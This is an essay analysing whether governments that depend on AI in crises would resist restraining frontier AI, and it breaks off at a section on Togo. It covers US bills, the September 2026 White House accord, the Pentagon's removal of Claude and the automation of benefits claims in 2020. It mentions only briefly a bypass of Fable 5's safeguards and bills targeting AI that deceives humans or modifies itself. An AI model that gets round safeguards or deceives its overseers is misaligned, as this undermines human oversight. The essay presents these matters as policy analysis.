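# Government dependence on AI in a crisis and the willingness to restrain its development

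## The claim and the kinds of restraint it concerns

Governments use artificial intelligence to answer enquiries, sort applications, search records and write software. Some writers on AI policy worry that states will come to rely on it so heavily that they will be unwilling to slow its development, even if officials conclude that it has become dangerous. They worry most about crises, meaning surges in demands on the state (claims, disorder, attacks or deficits) beyond what its ordinary staff and budget can meet. An agency that cannot hire fast enough may turn to AI to meet the immediate demand, and find a year later that it no longer has another way to do the work.

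The claim is that a government dependent on AI in a crisis would be unwilling to restrain frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, writing a program and checking a tax return. Restraint means any binding government measure that slows, limits or stops the development or release of frontier models. A company's promise does not count.

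Much depends on the difference between training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a network of computer chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time a clerk asks it a question. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts training a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and running it at a single cluster of only a few. A government could therefore halt training and keep using every model it already has.

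### Three kinds of crisis

Welfare claims are the first example. If a region loses a tenth of its jobs in one spring, a benefits office with staff for 2,000 new claims a week could receive 30,000. Each claim needs an identity check, a search of wage records and a decision, and the household gets no money until someone decides. Training new caseworkers takes months, but an AI model can read the documents and draft the decisions overnight.

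After a week of riots, a police force may have thousands of hours of video and many tips from the public. Its commanders must decide every evening where to send the officers they have. Software that searches the footage and ranks the tips saves them days.

Fiscal pressure works more slowly. A finance ministry whose interest bill is growing faster than its tax revenue can cut pensions, or it can cut administrative costs by letting AI do the work of clerks who leave. It may also hope that investment in AI will raise growth and therefore tax receipts. It would then be relying on the AI industry's future as well as its software, whereas the benefits office and the police force need only the software.

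### The four premises

The argument from such scenes to the claim has four premises.

1. Crises push governments to use more AI.
2. That use becomes dependence: reliance on a system for a function that matters, where no adequate replacement is available in time.
3. The dependence extends to continued frontier development, and not only to models already in service.
4. The cost that dependence adds to restraint outweighs the reasons for restraint, in the judgement of the people who decide.

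The conclusion needs all four. A government may use AI heavily during an emergency and stop using it a few months later. A ministry may be unable to pay benefits without a particular model and still have no stake in whether anyone builds a better one.

Restraining AI development has drawbacks for any government, such as lost investment, angry companies and the risk that a rival country may not follow. Dependence on AI adds to these drawbacks. A government that already thinks the ordinary drawbacks too great will refuse restraint anyway, and one that thinks the danger grave enough will accept restraint despite its dependence. Dependence changes the decision only when the danger seems grave enough to outweigh the ordinary drawbacks but not the added ones. Nobody knows how wide that middle range is, and it presumably shifts with each new incident or warning.

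### Where the idea comes from

A paper by Barnett, published in August 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, states the idea more explicitly than most. It examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they one day want to, and lists fifteen ways they could lose that option. Most are technical, such as chips spreading too widely for anyone to track or better methods letting developers train dangerous models on small clusters. Five are political, and the first of these is "societal dependence and public support."

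Barnett argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible losses from restraining it will grow. Investors will have put large sums into data centres on the assumption that models keep improving. People may also come to like what AI does for them, in medicine or as a companion, and oppose restraint for that reason. But lost jobs and criminal misuse could turn opinion in favour of restraint, and the losses would be smaller under a regime that let people go on using existing models, as Barnett's own design for a halt to training would.

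A table in the paper sorts the fifteen pathways by how hard they would be to undo. Five are "almost impossible" to reverse, including the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Dependence is in the middle category, "difficult", while the political influence of AI companies is "reversible". Barnett also marks dependence and company influence as making each other worse, which is plausible, since a supplier that a state cannot replace has strong leverage when lobbying it.

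Barnett supports these claims with argument rather than data. In the passage, he does not count the agencies that depend on AI, estimate how much they would lose through restraint, or give an example of a government that held back for this reason. He cites other arguments to support the claim that dependence will grow, including gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, according to which institutions become less responsive to people once they no longer need people's labour. The rating of "difficult" is Barnett's judgement.

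The passage also claims less than the four premises do. Barnett writes about society at large, does not discuss crises, and concludes that restraint would become politically harder, not that governments would refuse it. Barnett expects the risks of continued development to outweigh the immediate harm from stopping, but fears that the harm will be easier to see. A minister can count the claims that would go unpaid next week but can only forecast the danger from a model that does not yet exist.

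### Restraints from mild to severe

Whether dependence on AI would hinder a government from restraining its development depends a good deal on the kind of restraint. Six measures cover most of what legislators and researchers were discussing in 2026.

| Measure | Standing in the United States, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Enacted in three states; proposed in Congress |
| Testing before release | Voluntary at federal level; compulsory versions proposed |
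| Limits on who may use a model | Imposed on two models in June 2026, then lifted |
| Shutdown orders | Proposed |
| Ban on AI systems that improve themselves | Proposed |
| Caps on training | Proposed |

**Incident reporting** requires a developer to tell the authorities when a model does something dangerous. It barely counts as restraint, since a company can file its report and carry on, but it gives officials the information they need for stronger measures. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) discusses the choices California still faced in implementing its law, SB 53, a year after the legislature passed it. A House bill of 25 June would require developers to report their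 models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

Reporting is also part of a much broader proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. They promise compulsory safety frameworks, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

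**Testing before release** can delay a model or block it. The federal government has a testing centre in the Commerce Department. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), a commentary that favours much stricter rules, describes the centre's testing as voluntary and secret and its budget as about $10 million a year. Three bills would write testing into law. According to a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

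- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, to test models before release and before internal use.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it would leave the checking to independent organisations.

Hashim and colleagues remark that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This fits poorly with Kornbluh's description of the tests as "voluntary", and suggests that developers may find them harder to decline than their legal status implies.

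The bills also show how quickly the range of respectable options moved. A Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three later bills would override stronger state laws. Massachusetts may act before Congress. Its Senate has passed a requirement for independent testing of the most capable models, but the House version lacks it. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

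**Limits on who may use a model** are the only heavier measure the federal government imposed in 2026. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because, it said, it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts the episode.

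**Shutdown orders** go further because they take a running model out of service. The bill in that article's headline, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain a working off switch. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for failing to comply. The SAFE AI Act contains a similar emergency power that would take effect almost at once. Most of its other provisions would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest weakness. Kornbluh notes that an expert report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom proposes letting the state order shutdowns too.

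**A ban on AI systems that improve themselves** is meant to prevent AI from taking over the research that produces better AI and humans from losing track of the result. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September. Their bill would prohibit systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases. The SAFE AI Act is more flexible. It would let the federal testing centre require "specified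 levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as enough to forbid fully automated AI research.

**Caps on training** either stop developers from building more capable models or hold new models below a ceiling. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into building a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose an international ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which states would verify by tracking chips. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Political will is also lacking in Washington, where Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely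 to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a hostile president can still veto what they pass.

Britain had no statute written for frontier AI. The government's AI Security Institute tested leading models by agreement with their developers, so British testing was also voluntary.

This list orders the measures by how much they restrict development. A government that depended on AI would rank them differently. A shutdown order, near the middle of the list, could stop its benefits system the same day. So could a limit on users, if a company applied it as broadly as Anthropic did. A cap on training, at the far end, would leave every system already in use available. It would hurt a dependent state in the same way only if the state needed models that do not exist yet, so the claim requires its premise about continued development.

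### The White House accord of September 2026

At the end of 2026, the federal government's arrangement for the AI industry as a whole was an agreement that falls outside the definition of restraint. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, name a team responsible for preventing unintended intrusions, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the auditor's findings.

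Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text states that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. For now, the auditors answer to the companies. Görgen (2026), in the critical commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose sanctions.

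On 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord. Companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is still "nonbinding", according to Semafor, a news site quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

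On the day of the signing, Trump also launched America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people navigate government services. Rugaber and colleagues quote him as saying he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, and he pointed to the American lead over other countries. The chatbot was only a few hours old, so public dependence on it cannot explain his unwillingness to restrain AI. If the same administration refuses restraint in two years, with passport applications running through the chatbot, the refusal alone will not show that dependence caused it.

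## When a government depends on AI and when it merely uses it

On the day America.gov opened, the government could have switched off its chatbot without delaying any passports, because people could still apply the way they had the day before. In two years that may no longer be true, and traffic figures alone would not show the change. The department can do without even a busy chatbot while it keeps a staffed telephone line, but it would depend on the chatbot if it closed that line, even if traffic stayed the same.

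### Defining dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) offers a useful definition from sociology: one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants something the other controls, and falls as that thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. Dependence also rises with the difficulty of switching. A ministry that would have to shut its offices for a month to change suppliers is more dependent than one that could change overnight.

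Emerson then derived power from dependence. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, which he wrote as Pab = Dba. He measured power by the resistance A could overcome if it made a demand, so a supplier that makes no demands may have a good deal of power for years before anyone notices. The supplier also depends on the government for money, so the government has power over it too.

In Emerson's scheme, the weaker party can improve its position by wanting the thing less, finding other sources, giving the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or cutting off the stronger party's alternatives, for instance by joining forces with that party's other customers. It can also start to mind the stronger party's demands less. Emerson called this "cost reduction" and pointed out that it need not change the balance of power. For example, an agency may persuade itself that its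 supplier's terms are reasonable and still depend on the supplier just as much.

This scheme largely leaves out time, which matters a great deal in a crisis. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accounted for it in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), a book about relations between states. They distinguished sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it has had time to change its policies, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adjusted. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can turn to its own wells at moderate expense and the other has none, the second is more vulnerable.

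These ideas explain why the definition of dependence on AI has two parts. The function must matter, and no adequate replacement must be available in time. The replacement, or fallback, may be staff, older software or another supplier. The exit cost is the service, money and time the government loses when it stops using the system. How soon a replacement is needed depends on the work. A ministry digitising its archives can wait seven months for a new system, but a household without income cannot wait that long for support.

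### Heavy use, lock-in and capture

A government can use AI heavily without depending on it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one American official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI on unclassified networks, requires the team to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official defended this "edict" as a way to make people learn. If GenAI.mil went down, the team would presumably write its papers as it did before.

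Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial AI model at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. An office that got used to the faster pace would miss it badly, but it would become dependent only if it took on twelve times the work or cut the staff who used to do it, and so no longer had four hours for the same task.

Lock-in comes from contracts and file formats. A government may owe a fee for leaving early, or its records may be in a format that only one supplier's software can read. An adequate replacement may be available immediately, and the obstacle is the cost of switching. Governments can usually pay that cost, or change the law that makes them liable for it. But lock-in makes leaving more expensive, and an agency that puts off leaving for several years may lose its fallback in the meantime.

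Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate, perhaps because they hope to work there later or get most of their information from it. Capture and dependence may both lead a government to refuse to restrain frontier AI, but a captured regulator may not use AI at all, and a dependent agency may loathe its supplier. The remedies also have little in common. Spare caseworkers could make an agency less dependent on AI, but they would not change the incentives of a regulator who wants a job at an AI company.

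### What exactly the government depends on

When a government does depend on AI, it matters what exactly it depends on. It may depend on a particular company's model, which makes it vulnerable if that company goes bankrupt, raises its prices or decides to stop supplying it. For this kind of dependence, called supplier dependence, a rival's model is an adequate fallback.

Technology dependence is dependence on AI models, whoever supplies them. Switching to a rival supplier's model helps only if that model is still in service. If a legislature or a court took every suitable model out of use at once, the government would have to fall back on staff or older software, and it may no longer have either.

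Progress dependence is a need for AI models to keep improving beyond those already in service. A finance ministry would have it if it had borrowed heavily against growth it expected from better AI. An agency that defends computer networks might also have it if attackers kept acquiring better tools.

An order to shut down one model hurts a government that relies on that model's supplier (supplier dependence), and a general shutdown hurts one that relies on AI from any supplier (technology dependence). A cap on training hurts a government only if it relies on AI continuing to improve (progress dependence). The claim that dependence makes governments less willing to restrain AI development therefore needs evidence of progress dependence.

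### A backlog of claims

Take an agency that receives 1,000,000 benefit claims a month. Its staff can process 400,000, and an AI system processes the other 600,000. (The figures are invented.) If the system stops, unprocessed claims pile up at a steady rate:

backlog = (claims received − claims staff can process) × months without AI

Suppose a general shutdown order takes every suitable model out of service, and the agency needs seven months to recruit and train enough people to do the work. In a second case, only the agency's own supplier withdraws, and a rival's model takes over after a month. In a third, the government imposes a training freeze, which stops the training of more capable models but leaves existing ones in use.

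| Event | Months without AI | Backlog | Time to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General shutdown | 7 | 4,200,000 | 42 months |
| Loss of one supplier | 1 | 600,000 | 6 months |
| Training freeze | 0 | None | None |

The last column assumes that the agency can afterwards process 1,100,000 claims a month, enough to handle the new claims and 100,000 old ones. Backlogs clear slowly because new claims keep coming. If the agency took claims in the order they arrived, someone who applied on the day the seven months ended would wait nearly four months for a decision.

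After one month, 600,000 claims would be waiting after either a general shutdown or the loss of one supplier, so a minister could not tell the two apart from the figures. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the agency is equally sensitive to both events but much more vulnerable to the shutdown, which keeps adding 600,000 claims a month. A survey of AI use would not help the minister foresee this, because the AI does 60% of the work in every row of the table.

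The number of staff matters as much as anything about the AI. If the agency lets clerks go until those who remain can process only 200,000 claims a month, a seven-month shutdown of the AI leaves a backlog of 5.6 million claims. That is a third more than the same shutdown would have left before the staff cuts, even though the software hasn't changed.

The figure of zero for the training freeze is based on the assumption that the existing model stays good enough for the job and that its supplier keeps running it. If so, a minister who worried only about the backlog would have reason to oppose a general shutdown but not a training freeze.

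### How Claude became part of the Pentagon's work

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed an AI model from its classified networks in the middle of a war, which is about as demanding a test of dependence as anyone could have designed. The model was Claude, made by Anthropic, which in late 2024 became the first AI company to meet the requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

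Claude reached the US government through other companies' products. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* names two routes, Amazon's cloud service for top-secret data and the AI platform of Palantir, a defence software company. These routes put Claude on the screens of officials who monitored the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Palantir also built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which searches classified data and helps commanders find and rank targets.

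An agency could therefore rely on Claude without choosing it. Goodwin and Salem (2026) emphasize this in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, where they describe Claude as a common layer beneath systems the government already depends on, including Microsoft's Copilot, Amazon's Bedrock and Palantir's platforms. They also mention Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because nobody can reliably identify the programs it has helped to write. This would make it hard to certify that every trace of Claude was gone, but it is weaker evidence of dependence, because a program that Claude wrote keeps running after Claude is removed, and a human programmer or a rival model can maintain it.

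Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own. It ran on top of existing software, summarised information and was not connected to weapons. Commanders could probably have fought without it, though more slowly, and speed may matter a great deal in choosing targets.

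### The order to remove it

The dispute was over who sets the limits on military use of AI. The Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Officials knew that a break with Anthropic would be difficult, because Claude was then the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior official predicted that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" and promised to make the company "pay a price" for this. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts how defence leaders realised that Anthropic was indispensable and that they might lose access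 to it.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk in a post on X the same day. The government normally reserves that label for adversaries, according to *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026). Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced it the next day.

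Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) notes that he did so on the eve of the war with Iran. The replacements were not ready. Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to supply its Grok model for classified use, but sources doubted that it was an equivalent substitute. Google's and OpenAI's models were available only on unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the blacklisting, but the Pentagon was still testing models from all three companies in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

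The military therefore went to war using a model it had just called a security risk. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays a CBS News report of this. According to McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, sources told the Washington Post that forces would keep using Claude until a replacement arrived. For that period at least, the Pentagon seems to have met the definition of dependence, because finding and ranking targets mattered to it and no other model could yet do Claude's part of that work.

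### Three deadlines and several accounts of Maven

The date by which Claude had to be gone moved twice. Breaking Defense (2026) compared the orders.

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| First memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed both memos. They are almost identical, except that the April version no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon gained 33 days beyond Hegseth's original timetable by restarting the countdown.

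Davies's March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, but CBS News reported that she could exempt "mission-critical activities" where "no viable alternative exists". She would do this only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), and the unit concerned had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Her test is close to the definition of dependence, in which a function matters and has no adequate replacement. A list of the exemptions she granted would be the best available evidence of where the Pentagon depended on Claude and where people merely liked using it.

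The accounts of when Maven stopped using Claude do not fit together neatly:

- On 12 March Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that its products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).
- On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, reported.
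- On 7 July Goodwin and Salem wrote that Palantir platforms with Claude built in were "currently in use" in connection with operations involving Iran.
- On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

These statements may all be roughly right. The Marines could have left before the other services, and Goodwin and Salem may have been relying on reports from the spring. If Michael is correct, the switch came between late March and early summer, and the military replaced Claude first in the system where it mattered most and took longer to replace it elsewhere.

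Michael put the overall figure at "about 90%" of classified work, with the rest due by the end of September. Two of the three deadlines had already passed. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had "already" replaced Claude and that this had no operational impact.

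Both men had reasons to be positive about it. Michael's negotiations had collapsed, and Sankar sells software that lets customers switch models. Sankar can also vouch for Palantir's own systems better than for the last tenth of the Pentagon's classified work.

### What it cost to leave

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was "simple", and the magazine reported that it takes minutes. Replacing what people had built around Claude was slower, because technicians had to detach each integration separately and every replacement had to pass security reviews before it could enter a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

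Staff who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed a second look. Kahn expected them to keep checking for the same mistakes when the new model made different ones, and so to trust it too much at first. The most skilled users had the most to lose, because they had built the most elaborate working methods around Claude's strengths.

Some organisations had far less to do. O'Brien and Toropin reported that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single AI vendor for any part of its work. Anthropic's conduct probably made the change easier too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a smooth transition and said he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat. A supplier that had gone bankrupt, or had switched off its model in anger, would not have given the Pentagon six months to plan.

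Goodwin and Salem draw a harsher conclusion from the timetable. They argue that the government would have been badly placed to respond if Claude really had been a threat to national security, and that the six-month phase-out suggests officials did not believe in the threat. The second inference seems too quick, because an official who did believe in it might still have judged that pulling Claude out of a live targeting system was more dangerous than leaving it there until summer. But their first point holds despite the Pentagon's later success, because six or seven months, though respectable for a large software migration, is far too long in an emergency.

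### Rivals took Claude's place

Michael thought it was a mistake, regardless of one's opinion of Anthropic, that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". By October the department was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. Michael told Vincent that soldiers preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. The Pentagon had applied Emerson's remedy of finding other sources, which sharply reduced its dependence on a single supplier.

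Its technology dependence did not fall, because every replacement for Claude was another AI model, and the department was putting more of them into service. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is 4,000 hours of labour reduced to four. The figure comes from a vendor and leaves out how many of the old planners remain. But if it is even roughly right, the Pentagon could not go back to planning by hand at anything like the same pace.

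A general shutdown would therefore have been a much harder test, because it would have removed the substitutes along with Claude. The Pentagon's willingness to accept considerable difficulty in wartime to be rid of one company did not show that it would give up AI.

Michael's remarks show only slight signs of progress dependence. He objected to relying on a single model partly because it might not keep "up with the frontier", which would leave troops in a position he called "suboptimal". He wanted to buy the best existing model, and he could still do so under a training freeze that applied to every developer.

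The removal also did not restrain frontier AI. Unlike the export controls of June, the designation left Anthropic free to release its models to the public, and it did not limit what the company could train. It was meant to punish a supplier for keeping safety limits on military use. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

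That is an argument from dependence, and it suggests that dependence does not always make a government timid. Officials who feared that a supplier could interrupt their operations attacked the supplier. They had leverage because Anthropic needed its customers too, and the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Others in the industry may now hesitate to set their own limits. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that seventeen former officials from both parties asked the court to reconsider and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

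Goodwin and Salem object that decisions about how the state may use AI now happen in contract negotiations, where Congress and the public have no say. In the long run, they want the civil service to build its own AI tools. This would protect agencies from companies like Anthropic and from disputes like this one, but it would not reduce technology dependence. A government with its own model might be even less willing to see it switched off.

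### When there is no rival to turn to

The government's quarrel with SpaceX in 2025 went differently. That June, Trump fell out with Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company, and suggested cancelling its federal contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed the contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA. SpaceX's Dragon was the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's competing capsule had returned without its astronauts from its first crewed test flight the year before. Musk threatened to retire Dragon, which would have hurt NASA badly, but withdrew the threat within hours.

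The contracts survived. Trump and Musk later made up, so the shortage of substitutes was probably not the only reason, but it is hard to imagine the government giving NASA six months to find another spacecraft. Replacing a language model takes months because the rivals already exist, whereas a new crewed spacecraft takes years to develop and test. (One of the rivals that replaced Claude, as it happens, was Musk's.)

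An order that took all frontier models out of service would put a dependent agency in a position similar to NASA's. It would have to fall back on people it no longer employs and software it no longer maintains. A training freeze would stop work on new models but let the agency keep using the current ones.

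## Welfare claims and overloaded administration

In the week ending 14 March 2020, Americans filed 282,000 new claims for unemployment benefits. Two weeks later they filed roughly 24 times as many. The US Department of Labor first reported 6,648,000 claims for that week, then revised the figure to 6,867,000 in *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020).

The overloading of welfare administration in 2020 is the nearest real equivalent to the invented backlog in the previous section. It tests whether a crisis pushes governments towards automation and whether they can do without it afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because the software used in 2020 was far simpler than frontier AI. Most of it matched questions to stored answers or checked claims against fixed rules.

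### Why hiring could not keep up

*Unemployment Insurance* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that regular claims in the six states it examined were 10 to almost 25 times higher from March to May 2020 than in the same months of 2019. Florida increased its staff by 93% and still could not keep up. Minnesota officials calculated that they would have needed about 4,000 staff in total, which they called impractical.

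Finding staff took much longer than training them. Arizona normally took six to eight weeks to train someone to decide claims, and cut this to five. According to the Georgia State Auditor's *GDOL's Unemployment Insurance Pandemic Response* (2022), Georgia's labour department decided in May or June 2020 to expand its telephone unit and started recruiting in August, but the unit of 16 began taking calls only around April 2021. The department hired or rehired 137 people for its two main claims divisions, but so many others left that the divisions had only 53 more staff in mid-2021 than two years before.

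Training new recruits also takes up the time of experienced staff. California assigned its most experienced claims processors to train newcomers, which left them too little time to process claims (California State Auditor, 2021). The state quadrupled its call-centre staff to more than 5,600, but the share of calls it answered barely rose. Wisconsin expanded its customer service staff from 90 to about 800 in four months, partly by contracting the work out. A state can evidently find people to answer phones, but people who can decide disputed claims are scarcer, and Georgia did not permit contractors to decide them.

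Federal funding to run these agencies depends on the number of claims, so it shrinks when unemployment is low. Georgia's benefits unit lost 32% of its staff between 2013 and 2019. An agency is therefore likely to be at its smallest just before a recession, and keeping spare clerks as a fallback would mean paying them through years when they seem unnecessary.

### What the states automated

Calls to Illinois's unemployment agency had risen from about 3,000 a day to between 60,000 and 70,000, and the state had a chatbot running in 14 days. The software handled more than 3 million web enquiries in its first two weeks. The Illinois Department of Employment Security's *AI Chatbot & Telephony Agent* (2021) equates it to 4,000 extra agents for a year and says there is "no turning back".

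That document is an award entry, and it reports the number of conversations rather than the number of problems solved. The chatbot's first task was to give answers already available across several pages of the agency's website. If it had failed, people would have had to look for the answers there.

By June 2020, about half the states had a chatbot on their unemployment website, and most had been considering chatbots before the pandemic (Route Fifty, *States enlist chatbots for pandemic response*, 2020). Colorado's cost $680,000 (Rubino, *Colorado Enlists 'Virtual Agent' to Answer Unemployment Queries*, 2020). An agency can justify a chatbot at that price without a crisis, though the crisis clearly brought the decision forward.

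California automated something more important, the filing of the claims themselves. Before the surge its system could file about 30% of online claims without help from staff. By November 2020 it could file more than 90%. Two changes did most of this:

- In March the agency introduced an emergency tool that let claims through under looser rules. For example, if an applicant listed no wages but said that COVID-19 had affected their work, the tool filed the claim under a new federal programme that had no minimum wage requirement.
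- In October it began using ID.me, a commercial service that checks identities online. In the first eight weeks about 20% of the apparently legitimate claimants who tried it, just under 144,000 people, could not get through. They had to apply on paper or by phone, which made more work for staff.

California also sped up payments by checking less, which a government can evidently do faster than it can install software. In March the state's labour secretary told the agency to pay claimants before deciding whether they met key eligibility rules. In April the secretary told it to stop collecting the forms on which claimants confirmed every two weeks that they still qualified. The federal government had not waived those rules. The auditor warned that this had removed a barrier to fraud, and that honest claimants might have to pay money back.

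The auditor doubted that California would keep automating 90% of online claims once the emergency rules expired. The California Employment Development Department's *Our Audit Progress Report* lists as "fully implemented" the recommendation to keep as much of the automation as possible and build it permanently into the online system. So the automation stayed, at least in part. Dependence on it is plausible, because California processed more than 17 million claims between March and November 2020 and could not have recruited enough staff to file 90% of its online claims by hand.

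Auditors generally wanted more automation. Georgia's auditors recommended it, although the department denied that a lack of automation had caused the delays. Nobody seems to have asked what would happen if the new systems stopped.

The agencies depended most on much older technology. Many states still ran their benefits on software from the 1970s, and Georgia struggled to find programmers who knew COBOL, the language of its claims system. Georgia depended on that code because it could not pay claims without it or quickly replace it. But it had also left parts of the code in place for some forty years, which suggests that it did not need the technology to keep improving.

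### Novissi in Togo

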